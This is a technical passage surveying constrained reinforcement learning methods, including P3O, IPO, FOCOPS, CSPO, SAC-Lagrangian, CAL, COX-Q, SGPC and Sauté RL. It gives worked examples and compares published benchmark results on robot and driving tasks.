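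P3O clips the reward and cost terms separately, so a sample's cost can still affect the update after clipping has removed the gradient from its reward. For example, if an action has a reward advantage of 1, a cost advantage of 2 and a probability ratio of 1.3, the reward term is flat, but the penalty, when active, still pushes the ratio down. PPO-Lagrangian combines the two advantages before clipping, so a single clip applies to both.

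IPO, from Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, uses a logarithmic barrier instead. It maximises

L_R + log(d − C(π))/t,

where t sets how sharply the barrier rises. Its gradient is the same as that of a penalty with the multiplier 1/(t(d − C)). With a limit of 25 and t = 20, this multiplier is 0.005 at a cost of 15, 0.05 at 24 and 0.5 at 24.9. It depends only on the current cost, so it has no accumulated violations to work off.

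The one-number policy used earlier to study oscillation shows how the penalties differ. Its reward is −(x − 2)²/2, its cost is x and its cost limit is 1, so the optimum is x = 1 with a multiplier of 1.

| Penalty | Best x |
|---|---|
| ReLU, κ = 0.5 | 1.5 |
| ReLU, κ = 1 | 1 |
| ReLU, κ = 5 | 1 |
| Quadratic above the limit, weight 5 | 1.17 |
| Logarithmic barrier, t = 20 | 0.95 |
| Logarithmic barrier, t = 200 | 0.995 |

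Zhang, Shen and colleagues prove for the general problem that the ReLU penalty gives exactly the right answer as long as κ is at least the correct multiplier, so κ doesn't have to match it precisely, as the coefficient of a fixed linear penalty would. But a large κ makes a learner taking finite steps bounce across the limit, because the slope changes abruptly there. At κ = 5, it jumps from +1 just below the limit to −4 just above it. The worst-case error from using the old policy's states also grows in proportion to κ.

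The barrier always leaves some of the allowed cost unused. Liu and colleagues prove that this lowers the objective by at most 1/t per constraint if the optimal policy is strictly within the limits. In their experiments, a larger t raised both reward and cost and slowed convergence.

IPO's tendency to stay well below the constraint limit can be an advantage. When Liu and colleagues relaxed the limit on an apple-gathering task to one bomb per episode, IPO and CPO both earned about as much reward as their unconstrained counterparts. CPO hit about one bomb per episode, slightly more than an untrained policy, while IPO hit about 0.25. These outcomes are equally good under the CMDP objective, but most designers would prefer IPO's.

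### Solving first, then projecting

FOCOPS, the method of Zhang, Vuong and Ross, starts by ignoring the neural network. If the policy could be any probability distribution at all, CPO's problem would have a nearly explicit solution:

π*(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) exp((A_r − λA_c)/τ),

where τ controls how far the policy moves. Suppose the old policy chooses equally between two actions. The first has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2, and the second has −1 and −2. At τ = 1.5, the ideal policy chooses the first action 79 per cent of the time if λ = 0, half the time if λ = 0.5 and 21 per cent of the time if λ = 1.

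FOCOPS then trains the network to imitate π* by minimising the average of

KL(π‖π_old) − ρ(A_r − λA_c)/τ,

leaving out any state where the KL divergence has already passed a threshold. In theory λ and τ come from a separate optimisation problem for each batch. That is too expensive, so the practical algorithm fixes τ and updates λ by the ordinary rule. FOCOPS therefore has the same lagging multiplier as PPO-Lagrangian. The main difference is that it limits policy change with a KL penalty and a threshold instead of a clip.

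Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) propose CUP in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*. CUP first improves the policy for reward alone, which may break the cost limit, then looks for the closest policy whose predicted cost is acceptable. The second step minimises KL(π‖π_mid) + λρA_c, up to a constant factor on the cost term, where π_mid is the improved policy and λ still has to be learned. Yang and colleagues object that CPO and PCPO rely on convex approximations whose error nobody has bounded, and they extend the theory to the generalised advantage estimates that PPO uses.

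Constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO), which Xu, Liang and Lan introduced in 2021, has no multiplier. Each update maximises ρA_r if the measured cost is within the limit plus a small tolerance, and minimises ρA_c otherwise. In the two-weight example, with steps of length 0.2 and no tolerance, a learner at the boundary would use about 59 per cent of its updates to increase reward and the rest to undo the increase in x. Its return would grow by about 0.08 per update, compared with 0.2 for CPO, which can increase y without changing x.

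### Starting above the limit

An untrained policy often breaks the limit, and the methods respond differently.

| Method | Update while the policy is above the limit |
|---|---|
| CPO | Takes the best step that reaches the limit, or reduces cost alone if none does |
| PCPO | Takes a reward step, then projects back as far as necessary |
| P3O | Follows reward and cost together, with weight κ on cost |
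| IPO | Has no defined loss, since the logarithm of a negative number does not exist, and needs a separate recovery phase |
| FOCOPS and CUP | Follow reward and cost together while λ rises |
| CRPO | Reduces cost alone |

FOCOPS's theorem assumes a feasible starting policy. Zhang, Vuong and Ross report that training began above the limit on a swimming task and a circle task, and that the rising multiplier brought the policy close to the limit on both.

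A policy can also meet a limit early in training and break it later. Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained a robot with separate limits on contact with hazards and pillars. At first the robot violated the hazard limit but rarely reached a pillar. As it learned to move faster, the pillar limit became harder to meet. P3O eventually satisfied both limits when it used both penalties, but training with either penalty alone left the other cost uncontrolled.

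### Legged robots

Walking robots have many physical limits, such as the maximum torque in each joint, and tend to exceed some of them from the start. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to avoid the slow work of designing many reward terms and choosing a coefficient for each. They trained controllers for several legged robots of different shapes to cross difficult terrain, using two types of constraint and their own policy-optimisation algorithm.

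P3O suits this setting because each additional constraint adds only one term to the loss, whereas CPO's simple formula for λ covers only one constraint. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) uses a normalised version of P3O, which divides the cost advantages by their standard deviation and rescales the excess cost to match, so the same κ can work for costs measured in different units.

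*CaT* (2024) compared its method, which turns constraint violations into episode terminations, with normalised P3O and two stricter approaches on flat ground in simulation. The robot learned nothing when every violation ended the episode, possibly because an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so it never receives useful feedback. Enforcing all the constraints rigidly also failed. This supports methods that can learn from an infeasible start, but PPO-Lagrangian can too, and it was not part of the flat-ground comparison.

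### Results on speed and navigation tasks

The original papers report results that favour their own methods. Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested P3O on a circle task with a cost limit of 50, using five seeds. P3O achieved a return of 254 at a cost of 46, compared with 214 at 58 for CPO, 232 at 35 for FOCOPS and 190 at 28 for PPO-Lagrangian. Zhang, Vuong and Ross tested FOCOPS on six walking, running and swimming tasks with speed limits, using ten seeds. FOCOPS had the highest return on five tasks but slightly exceeded the limit on two of the six, while CPO met all six limits.

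The most striking gap was on the humanoid, where FOCOPS scored 4,530 and PPO-Lagrangian only 471. The gap did not recur in the benchmark on OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* page. After ten million training steps on a similar humanoid task, PPO-Lagrangian scored 6,624 and FOCOPS 6,489, both with costs well within the limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian's earlier failure therefore probably came from the implementation or the training budget rather than the adaptive penalty.

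OmniSafe's benchmark covers six speed tasks and eight navigation tasks. The table shows the number of tasks with an average cost of at most 25, and the average cost and return over the navigation tasks.

| Method | Speed limits met (of 6) | Navigation limits met (of 8) | Navigation cost | Navigation return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 3 | 32.6 | 4.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 2 | 28.7 | 8.0 |
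| CPO | 6 | 0 | 40.1 | 7.8 |
| PCPO | 6 | 1 | 42.8 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 5 | 1 | 33.7 | 5.5 |
| CUP | 6 | 1 | 78.6 | 4.1 |
| P3O | 4 | 0 | 50.3 | −0.1 |

Predicting the cost of an update works well on the speed tasks and badly on navigation. This is probably because speed depends directly on the robot's movements, while contact with a hazard is rarer and depends on a layout that changes every episode, so the cost advantages are noisier. The measurements are also noisy. FOCOPS's cost on the easier Car goal task was 31.7 with a standard deviation of 93.5, so the exact counts matter less than the general pattern.

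Defenders of CPO say it keeps more reward, and it does have a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian on navigation tasks. That advantage seems to come from its base algorithm, TRPO, rather than from how it handles the constraint, because TRPO-Lagrangian has a slightly higher return than CPO and a much lower cost on the same tasks.

P3O's poor result also calls for caution. Tomilin and colleagues trained for 500 million steps instead of ten million, and P3O came first more often than any other method they compared. Its performance evidently depends heavily on the length of training, the settings or both.

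### Results with tuning for each task

Tuning changes the usual view that CPO trades safety for reward. Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, compared four constrained methods on 16 tasks, tuned them separately for each task and averaged the results over four seeds. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each met the limit on 13 tasks. CPO averaged 0.35 of unconstrained TRPO's return, and TRPO-Lagrangian averaged 0.48. Gronauer counted TRPO-Lagrangian as the best of the four on ten tasks.

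The running tasks provide better evidence for CPO. On these, an agent quickly learns to exceed the speed limit and has to cut its cost sharply early in training. On three of the four, a primal-dual method that applied a learned multiplier to trust-region steps finished with costs 3.6 to 5.7 times the cost limit, while CPO finished at 0.96 to 1.05 times the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian, which also learns its multiplier, met the limit on two of those three tasks but finished at 1.6 times it on the third. A constraint inside the update therefore helps most when cost rises faster than a learned multiplier can adjust. Gronauer measured safety only at the end of training, so these results do not show how much harm each method would have caused before then.

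The claim that these methods need no multiplier schedule is true of CPO, PCPO and CRPO. P3O and IPO instead require choosing κ and t, respectively, and FOCOPS and CUP still need a learning rate for λ. FOCOPS at least seems easy to tune. Removing the upper bound on its multiplier reduced performance by 0.3 per cent on average, and using other values of τ reduced it by 7.4 per cent.

### Combining a multiplier with a correction in the update

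*CSPO* (2026) keeps PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier and adds a correction that acts only above the limit. To first order, the shortest change in the policy's weights that removes an excess cost of G has length G/‖b‖, where b is again the gradient of the cost. With an excess of 10, that length is 5 if the gradient's length is 2, but only 0.5 if it is 20. CSPO therefore minimises

−L_R + λG + (α/2) max(0, G)² / ‖b‖²,

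where G is the predicted excess after the update and α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0 this is essentially PPO-Lagrangian, and without the division by ‖b‖² it resembles an augmented Lagrangian.

Its developers compared 12 methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. These are some of the navigation results, with cost in brackets after return. C-TRPO is a recent relative of CPO that reshapes the trust region to contain only policies predicted to be safe.

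| Method | Car button | Car goal | Point button | Point goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.85 (33.3) | 26.67 (27.4) | 7.02 (25.0) | 22.58 (26.9) |
| C-TRPO | 0.65 (34.8) | 23.07 (28.3) | 6.50 (28.9) | 19.34 (24.8) |
| IPO | 1.13 (34.7) | 27.41 (27.1) | 7.92 (28.6) | 23.35 (27.5) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.52 (25.8) | 27.70 (26.8) | 9.05 (24.1) | 21.78 (22.0) |
| CSPO | 0.70 (23.4) | 27.11 (24.0) | 10.15 (24.4) | 23.79 (23.7) |

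CSPO met the limit on all nine tasks and PPO-Lagrangian on five. IPO met it on only one, although in theory its barrier should keep a feasible policy within the limit. CPO's violations were small on three of the four navigation tasks. They were much smaller than in OmniSafe's table, even though this comparison also used the OmniSafe library.

CSPO's margin over PPO-Lagrangian is modest, and the CSPO paper sets α separately for each family of tasks, at 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation. The paper also acknowledges that the correction depends on an accurate cost gradient, which is hard to estimate when unsafe events are rare.

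## The case for SAC with cost critics

SAC's main attraction for constrained learning is that it needs fewer environment steps than PPO, because it can use a single collision in its replay buffer for many updates. If SAC needed a tenth as many steps as PPO, it would have fewer collisions during training unless it collided at least ten times as often per step.

Some experiments support this view. In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) trained CPO and SAC-Lagrangian for three million steps each on the easier Point goal task. CPO finished with a return of 7.1 and SAC-Lagrangian with 20.6, at similar costs (19.4 and 21.3). In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) counted collisions and departures from the road while agents learned to drive in simulation. Depending on the scenario, PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier had between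 3,697 and 5,513 over 512,000 steps, and SAC-Lagrangian had between 1,570 and 1,965.

The drawback of SAC is that it must predict its policy's cost largely from data collected by other policies. Most research on constrained SAC deals with errors in that prediction.

### Building SAC-Lagrangian

SAC-Lagrangian stores the cost of each transition beside its reward and adds a cost critic, Q_c(s, a). For a stored transition with cost c and next state s′, it samples a new action a′ from the current policy and trains the cost critic towards

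y_c = c + γQ̄_c(s′, a′),

where the bar again marks a copy that lags behind the critic.

The reward critics' target includes the entropy bonus, −α log π(a′|s′), but the cost critic's target leaves it out because the limit applies only to harm. Including the bonus could hide violations. Suppose a robot has two motors and SAC holds the policy's entropy at the usual target of −2. At α = 0.01 the bonus averages −0.02 per step, or about −2 over the discounted future at γ = 0.99. A policy with a true discounted cost of 3 would then appear to have a cost of about 1.

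The actor minimises

α log π(a|s) − Q_r(s, a) + λQ_c(s, a),

where Q_r is the lower of the two reward critics' predictions. As in ordinary SAC, the gradient passes through the action. If raising a motor command increases the predicted return by 3 per unit and the predicted cost by 2, the policy raises the command when λ is below 1.5 and lowers it when λ is above, leaving entropy aside.

There are two common ways to update λ. The first averages the cost critic's predictions over states from the replay buffer and raises λ if the average exceeds the limit. The second uses the measured cost of recent episodes, as PPO-Lagrangian does.

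Ha, Xu and colleagues applied SAC-Lagrangian to a physical legged robot in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020). The robot learned to walk on flat ground, a soft mattress and a doormat with crevices, which shows that the method can work on hardware. However, according to *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022), the study constrained the cost of each step, so it did not test whether a cost critic can keep the total cost of a long episode within a limit.

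### Converting the limit

Before comparing the cost critic's discounted predictions with an episode limit, the algorithm has to discount the limit too. For an episode of T steps with limit d, Li and colleagues use the conversion

discounted limit = d(1 − γᵀ) / (T(1 − γ)).

With the usual limit of 25 over 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, this gives the earlier figure of about 2.5. An error of 1 in the critic's prediction therefore corresponds to about ten unsafe steps per episode.

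The conversion assumes that costs arrive at a steady rate. Suppose a robot is safe for 500 steps and then spends 25 consecutive steps in a hazard. The discounted cost is about 0.15 when measured from the start of the episode and about 22 when measured from just before the robot enters the hazard. Whether the policy appears to meet the limit of 2.5 therefore depends on which states the algorithm averages over. Updating λ from measured episode costs avoids the conversion.

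### Why the predicted cost is too low

A reward critic can be wrong by a constant and still rank actions correctly. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that errors in cost predictions matter more, because the algorithm compares these predictions with a fixed limit. If the prediction is on the wrong side of the limit, λ moves in the wrong direction.

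The critic's errors are also likely to make the policy less safe. When λ is positive, the actor favours actions with a low predicted cost, and some of those predictions are too low. Suppose every action in a state has a true discounted cost of 3, and the critic independently predicts either 2 or 4 for each, with equal probability. The predictions are right on average, but the lower of two averages 2.5, and the lowest of ten is almost always 2. SAC's actor uses the critic's gradient to search a continuous range of actions, so it is well suited to finding these underestimates.

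Bootstrapping, the use of the critic's own predictions in its targets, then spreads the error to earlier states. If each target is too low by 0.01, the error can build up to 1 at γ = 0.99. The critic's average may then be 2.3 when the true discounted cost is 3.3. λ falls even though an episode contains about 33 unsafe steps, and a lower λ reduces the actor's penalty for risky actions. New experience should eventually correct the critic, since the agent tries the underestimated actions and stores their costs, but this is slow if violations are rare and recent transitions make up a small part of each training sample.

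SAC uses the lower of two critics' predictions to guard against overestimated rewards. For cost, the actor exploits underestimates, so using the lower prediction makes the problem worse. If two cost critics predict 2.2 and 3.0 and the limit is 2.5, the lower prediction is within the limit, but the average (2.6) and the higher prediction exceed it. Reusing the reward critics' code for the cost critics introduces this bias. The pseudocode in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) uses the lower of two cost critics' predictions and also keeps the entropy term in the cost critics' targets. Its multipliers respond to measured costs, however, so these errors affect only the actor.

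To measure the bias, Wu and colleagues ran SAC-Lagrangian's current policy for 100 episodes at various points in training and compared the policy's actual discounted cost with the critic's prediction. On both of their example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the policy often exceeded the cost limit.

Hogewind and colleagues had the same problem when training Safety Gym robots from camera images. The critic's bias kept the agent from learning safe policies, and standard corrections did not fix it. They therefore set λ from the actual cost of each training episode, and the method then learned a safe policy on five of six tasks. On the sixth, a goal task with the four-legged Doggo, the cost ended slightly above the limit of 25. Tripling the multiplier's learning rate made the robot safer but reduced its return.

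Updating the Lagrange multiplier λ from measured costs removes the effect of a uniform error in the cost critic, because λ rises until the real cost meets the limit. This does not correct errors that differ between actions, so if the critic underestimates the cost of one hazard more than another, the actor will still prefer the first.

### Old data and runaway values

The measured costs used to update λ must also be recent. Suppose a full replay buffer holds a million transitions with a cost rate of 0.05, double the usual limit, and the agent then stops incurring costs. The buffer's average cost would stay above the limit for another 500,000 steps, and an update based on that average would keep raising λ until then.

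Roy and colleagues found that frequent multiplier updates on large samples of old data caused significant overshoot. But if the updates use only fresh data, a small sample is noisy and waiting for a larger one slows learning. In their smaller test environment, they updated the multipliers every 2,000 steps using the latest 2,000 transitions, and the SAC networks every 200 steps.

A critic-based update of λ reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because it evaluates the current policy's actions in states that old policies visited. Those states may include many positions beside hazards that the robot now avoids. A critic that takes only the state as input also learns the risk under the mixture of policies in the buffer rather than under the current policy, as Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026) acknowledge of their own critic in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*.

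A multiplier can also grow without bound. To simulate a constraint that takes a long time to satisfy, Roy and colleagues first required an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, then switched to a feasible requirement after 7.5 million steps. By then the multiplier was so large that the critic's loss diverged and performance collapsed. Training stayed stable when they normalised the weights on reward and costs to sum to one.

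Even with normalisation, an agent given five constraints at once satisfied them all but never learned to reach its goal. It learned to do both when another constraint required it to reach the goal in 99 per cent of episodes.

The cost critic's predictions can also keep falling below the true cost. Costs in these benchmarks are never negative, so the true discounted cost can't be either, but an ordinary network can still predict a negative value. If it predicts −1 for the next state and the current cost is 0, the target is −0.99 with a discount factor of 0.99. The actor favours actions with low predicted costs, which can push the targets lower still. Replacing negative targets with zero stops this, but it doesn't correct underestimates that are above zero, such as a prediction of 0.5 for a state whose true discounted cost is 3.

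Simsir and colleagues rule out negative values by changing the critic's target to γᵏ, where k is the number of steps until the first violation. This target always lies between 0 and 1. It doesn't depend on how many violations follow, so they use recent episode costs to set the strength of the penalty.

### When α and λ both move

SAC-Lagrangian has two multipliers acting on the same policy. For given critics, the ideal policy chooses actions with probability proportional to

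exp((Q_r − λQ_c)/α).

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut with a predicted return of 10 and a cost of 3, or a detour with a return of 9 and a cost of 1. A limit of 2.5 on average cost allows the robot to take the shortcut up to 75 per cent of the time.

| α | Short cut chosen at λ = 0 | Expected cost at λ = 0 | λ needed to meet the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.46 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 99% | 2.99 | 0.39 |
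| 0.05 | almost always | 3.00 | 0.47 |

When SAC lowers α, the cost can rise even if λ and the critics stay the same. Conversely, a large λ widens the differences between the actions' scores and makes the policy less random, so SAC raises α to restore entropy. For a robot beside a hazard, the extra randomness may cause more contact, which raises λ again.

Changing λ much more slowly than the policy gives α time to adjust. On velocity tasks, Liu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for λ and 0.0003 for the actor. Another option is to fix α, as Li and colleagues did for navigation, although they adjusted it automatically for velocity and driving tasks.

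### CAL

Wu and colleagues' own method, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), replaces the single cost critic with an ensemble. The critics share the same data and design but start from different random weights. Where data are plentiful they should agree, and where data are scarce they tend to differ. CAL therefore estimates the cost as

average prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions.

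Suppose four critics predict 2.0, 2.4, 2.8 and 2.0. Their average is 2.3 and their standard deviation is about 0.33. Adding k standard deviations to the average gives an estimate of 2.47 at k = 0.5 and 2.96 at k = 2. With a limit of 2.5, the first estimate would lower λ slightly and the second would raise it.

CAL uses this upper estimate both to update λ and to train the actor, so the actor avoids actions on which the critics disagree as well as actions they agree are costly. It also uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds the damping described earlier for PPO. In the actor's loss, the weight on cost becomes

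max(0, λ + β(estimated cost − limit)),

where β sets the strength of the quadratic penalty. The table applies this to the four predictions, with λ = 0.5 and β = 10.

| Cost estimate | Value | Weight on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the four | 2.00 | 0 |
| Average (k = 0) | 2.30 | 0 |
| k = 0.5 | 2.47 | 0.16 |
| k = 2 | 2.96 | 5.13 |

The same predictions can thus produce no penalty or a very strong one, depending on how cautiously the algorithm combines them. A high k makes violations less likely but may exclude good policies that are actually safe. Wu and colleagues argue that the augmented Lagrangian reduces this problem over time by keeping the policy from oscillating. In their account, new data then accumulate around one behaviour, the critics' predictions converge and the safety margin shrinks. On two tasks where they tracked the ensemble, the standard deviation fell towards zero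 and the estimate approached the true cost.

Disagreement between critics measures only part of the uncertainty, because those trained on the same data can make the same mistake. On the harder Point button task, where violations are rare, even the upper estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training.

The experiments used four critics on velocity tasks and six on Safety Gym, with k = 0.5 on every task but one. When data were limited, CAL outperformed three other off-policy methods, including SAC with a PID-controlled multiplier. On most tasks, it also matched the return of the best on-policy method with far fewer samples than the five million those methods received. However, the barrier method IPO had higher returns on several Safety Gym tasks. No on-policy method met the cost limit on every task.

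Removing either component seriously hurt performance. With k = 0, the agent violated the limit much more often, and on two button tasks its cost never settled within the limit. With β = 0, return and cost oscillated severely. Setting β too large slowed improvement in return.

CAL also made 20 training updates per environment step on most tasks, far more than the other off-policy methods make by default. Those updates, rather than the ensemble, could explain its efficiency, so Wu and colleagues tried higher update rates for the other methods on two tasks. The extra updates increased their returns but did not help them satisfy the constraints.

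CAL was tested on an advertising platform, a setting closer to practical use. It set bids for 47,244 advertisers and had to achieve a target return on each one's spending. It could change its policy only once a week, while the platform collected 51.2 million records with the old one. In the fourth week, CAL brought in far more in payments than the next best method, CUP (226 against 96 on a rescaled measure). It still missed the target often, in 17.3 per cent of cases, compared with 19.5 per cent for CUP.

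The benchmark results may depend on how informative the cost signal is. CAL's velocity experiments used the robot's speed as the cost, which gives the critics a useful number at every step. When the cost could only be 0 or 1, Li and colleagues found that 20 updates per step quickly made CAL too cautious, so they reduced the rate to one.

### Constrained optimistic exploration

CAL makes cost predictions more cautious but does not separately limit exploration. An off-policy agent can collect data with a different policy from the one it will finally use, for example by trying actions whose value is uncertain but might be high. COX-Q, an algorithm by Li and colleagues, explores this way while trying to keep the cost incurred during data collection within the limit.

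At each step, COX-Q shifts the average action of the SAC policy before sampling. If the predicted cost is within the limit, the shift follows the gradient of an optimistic estimate of return. If the predicted cost is over the limit, COX-Q starts from the reward gradient minus λ times the cost gradient, then adjusts the direction so that the predicted return does not fall and the predicted cost does not rise.

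If a robot has two equally variable motors, the reward gradient is (1, 0), the cost gradient is (1, −1) and λ is 0.2, then the combined direction is (0.8, 0.2). A step of (0.8, 0.2) would raise the predicted cost by 0.6. Removing the part that points along the cost gradient leaves (0.5, 0.5), which raises the predicted return by 0.5 and leaves the predicted cost unchanged.

COX-Q then chooses how far to shift the action. If the predicted cost is 2.2, the limit is 2.5, and a full step would add 0.6, it takes half a step. If the predicted cost is already over the limit and the chosen direction would increase it, COX-Q doesn't shift the action. It also adjusts the maximum step based on the average cost of recent transitions.

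These calculations depend on accurate critics. COX-Q uses five critics for reward and five for cost, and each predicts a distribution of outcomes instead of a single average. On velocity tasks, the algorithm pools each set of predictions and discards some of the highest for reward and some of the lowest for cost, to counter overestimated rewards and underestimated costs. On navigation tasks, discarding predictions could suppress learning from rare events, so the algorithm uses a pessimistic estimate from the upper part of the cost distribution.

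Li and colleagues tested COX-Q with ten seeds on four velocity tasks and five navigation tasks. On the velocity tasks, training costs stayed near or below the limit for most of training, while other methods exceeded it on at least one task. (The paper gives this limit as 5 in one place and 25 in another, so the strictness of the test is unclear.)

The exploration rule made little difference on navigation. The reward and cost gradients conflicted in fewer than 10 per cent of early steps. The critics still underestimated costs early in training, which led to violations. Li and colleagues conclude that this underestimation, not exploration, is the main obstacle when costs are rare.

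The driving experiments set a limit close to zero. The table first lists unsafe events during training, then collisions in 2,000 test episodes. ORAC is an earlier method that explores optimistically without limiting the cost of doing so. Here it used the same type of critics as COX-Q.

| Scenario | SAC-Lagrangian | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,570 / 194 | 1,544 / 186 | 3,215 / 97 | 1,665 / 99 |
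| Intersection | 1,755 / 33 | 739 / 23 | 3,589 / 18 | 1,123 / 12 |
| T-junction | 1,965 / 55 | 1,675 / 36 | 3,837 / 28 | 1,794 / 21 |

The comparison with ORAC is the best evidence for the exploration rule. COX-Q had at most about half as many unsafe events as ORAC in training, and similar or fewer collisions in testing. ORAC also failed to finish 887 of its overtaking episodes in time, whereas every COX-Q overtaking episode either finished in time or ended with an unsafe event.

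CAL, however, was safer than COX-Q during training in all three scenarios, and COX-Q was safer afterwards. The better choice depends on whether training takes place in a simulator or on a real road. Small differences mean little because each method had only one training run per scenario.

### SGPC

Safety-guiding policy constraint (SGPC) addresses oscillation around the cost limit by adding a second pressure toward safety that does not weaken when λ falls.

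During each actor update, SGPC takes the action that the policy proposes in a stored state and generates random variations of it. It gives each candidate the score

0.1 × size of the change + predicted cost above the limit,

and picks the lowest. Suppose the limit is 2.5 and the original action has a predicted cost of 3.0. Leaving it unchanged scores 0.5. A change of size 0.1 that lowers the cost to 2.8 scores 0.31, and a change of size 0.3 that lowers it to 2.4 scores 0.03, so SGPC picks the last. If the original action is already within the limit, it stays unchanged.

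The actor's loss then includes a penalty on the distance between the original action and the safer one, weighted by a new multiplier, μ. This multiplier rises whenever SGPC finds a safer alternative and never falls. Half of the loss uses this guidance and half is the ordinary SAC-Lagrangian loss. SGPC changes only how the agent is trained and does not filter its actions, so the agent still executes the original action.

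Because the search relies on the cost critic, SGPC also corrects the critic's average prediction. If the critic predicts 2.0 on average and the latest episodes had an average discounted cost of 3.0, SGPC adds 1.0 to every prediction in the search. Liu and colleagues describe this as a heuristic, since the two averages cover different states. The correction cannot fix errors that vary between actions.

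The evaluation used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. The table shows the average return, with cost in brackets.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | SAC with PID | SAC with SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant velocity | 1,331 (22.1) | 1,618 (27.9) | 2,886 (7.0) |
| Half-cheetah velocity | 3,322 (195.3) | 2,521 (3.0) | 2,658 (0.0) |
| Hopper velocity | 932 (17.1) | 1,128 (34.1) | 1,121 (4.0) |
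| Walker2d velocity | 921 (27.1) | 1,608 (17.1) | 2,831 (1.5) |
| Humanoid velocity | 5,974 (0.5) | 5,697 (8.9) | 6,006 (0.0) |
| Point goal | 20.6 (21.3) | 26.2 (26.5) | 25.6 (12.6) |
| Car goal | 34.8 (25.9) | 34.8 (23.1) | 31.8 (13.0) |
| Point button | 32.6 (26.9) | 33.2 (22.0) | 29.4 (14.4) |

SGPC stayed within the cost limit on all eight tasks, compared with five for SAC with PID and four for SAC-Lagrangian. Its returns were also far higher on Ant and Walker2d, probably because training was more stable. The standard deviation of SAC-Lagrangian's return on Ant was 1,789, compared with 96 for SGPC. On the Car goal and Point button tasks, SGPC's cost was only about half the limit, and its returns were lower than those of SAC with PID, which also stayed within the limit.

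With the cost limit reduced to 5, SGPC still did much better than SAC-Lagrangian on Walker2d, with a return of 2,601 at a cost of 0.08, compared with 578 at 10.4. On the Point goal task, SGPC's return was only 18.7, while a PID-controlled version of TD3 reached 22.8 and also met the limit.

SGPC's results varied considerably with the number of candidate actions, although Liu and colleagues consider the method relatively insensitive to its settings. On Hopper, the average cost was 4.0 with 16 candidates, 41.9 with 64, 18.9 with 256 and 1.0 with 1,024. On the Point goal task, the return was 25.6 with 64 candidates. With the other numbers it was about 20, with a standard deviation of about 10, which is what four runs at 25 and one at zero would produce. SAC-Lagrangian had a similar return and spread on this task, 20.6 with a standard deviation of 10.3, so SGPC's higher return with 64 candidates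 may come from one fewer failed run. The experiments did not include CAL or COX-Q, so they don't show whether guiding the actor works better than making its cost estimates more cautious.

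## The case for changing the environment and leaving the algorithm alone

A learning algorithm receives only observations, rewards and an end-of-episode flag from its environment. A designer can write a constraint into any of these and then train ordinary PPO or SAC, without a multiplier or cost critic. The designer implements this as a wrapper, a layer of code between the environment and the learner.

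### Sauté RL

Suppose a robot can finish its task by a short route through a hazard or a longer route around it. Whether the short route keeps the episode within its limit depends on how many unsafe steps the robot has already taken, and an ordinary policy has no access to that number. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, therefore add the unspent share of the cost limit, z, to the observation. Each episode starts with z = 1, and after a step with cost c the wrapper sets

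z ← z − c/d.

The general version also discounts costs, but the version used in the experiments does not. Once z is below zero, the wrapper replaces every reward with a penalty of −n. In the episode below, the limit d is 2 and n is 10. The reward is 1 for a safe step and 3 for a step through the hazard.

| Step | z before the step | Cost | Original reward | Reward the learner receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
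| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | −10 |
| 6 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | −10 |

The agent exceeds the limit at step 4 but still receives that step's reward. The penalty starts at step 5 and lasts until the episode ends, because costs are never negative and so z cannot recover. With 100 steps left and γ = 0.99, the discounted penalties add up to about 634.

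PPO's critic takes z as an input, so it can learn that the same position has a much lower value once the budget is gone. Step 4 then gets a large negative advantage. From step 5 onwards, every action earns −10, so the advantages shrink towards zero and the policy learns nothing from the rest of the episode. An untrained robot that uses up its budget early wastes most of a batch. The penalty is also sparse, since the first unsafe steps change z but don't reduce the reward.

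In SAC, the replay buffer stores z as part of each state, along with the altered reward, and the formula for the critic's target stays the same. The critic has to build up the −634 by bootstrapping through many transitions with a negative z. A large penalty also stretches the Q-values, which upsets the balance between reward and the temperature α. Sootla and colleagues note that the extra input can reduce sample efficiency and suggest using the known update for z to recover some of it. With SAC, this could mean replaying one stored transition with several budgets.

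As n goes to infinity, the optimal policy keeps every episode within the budget with probability one, provided some policy can. This is stricter than the CMDP's limit on average cost. With a finite penalty, the optimal policy may still risk breaking the budget. Suppose a crossing earns 20 if it succeeds and incurs a total penalty of P if it breaks the budget, while standing still earns nothing. Crossing is then better whenever the probability of breaking the budget is below 20/(20 + P), which is 67 per cent at P = 10, 17 per cent at P = 100 and 2 per cent at P = 1,000.

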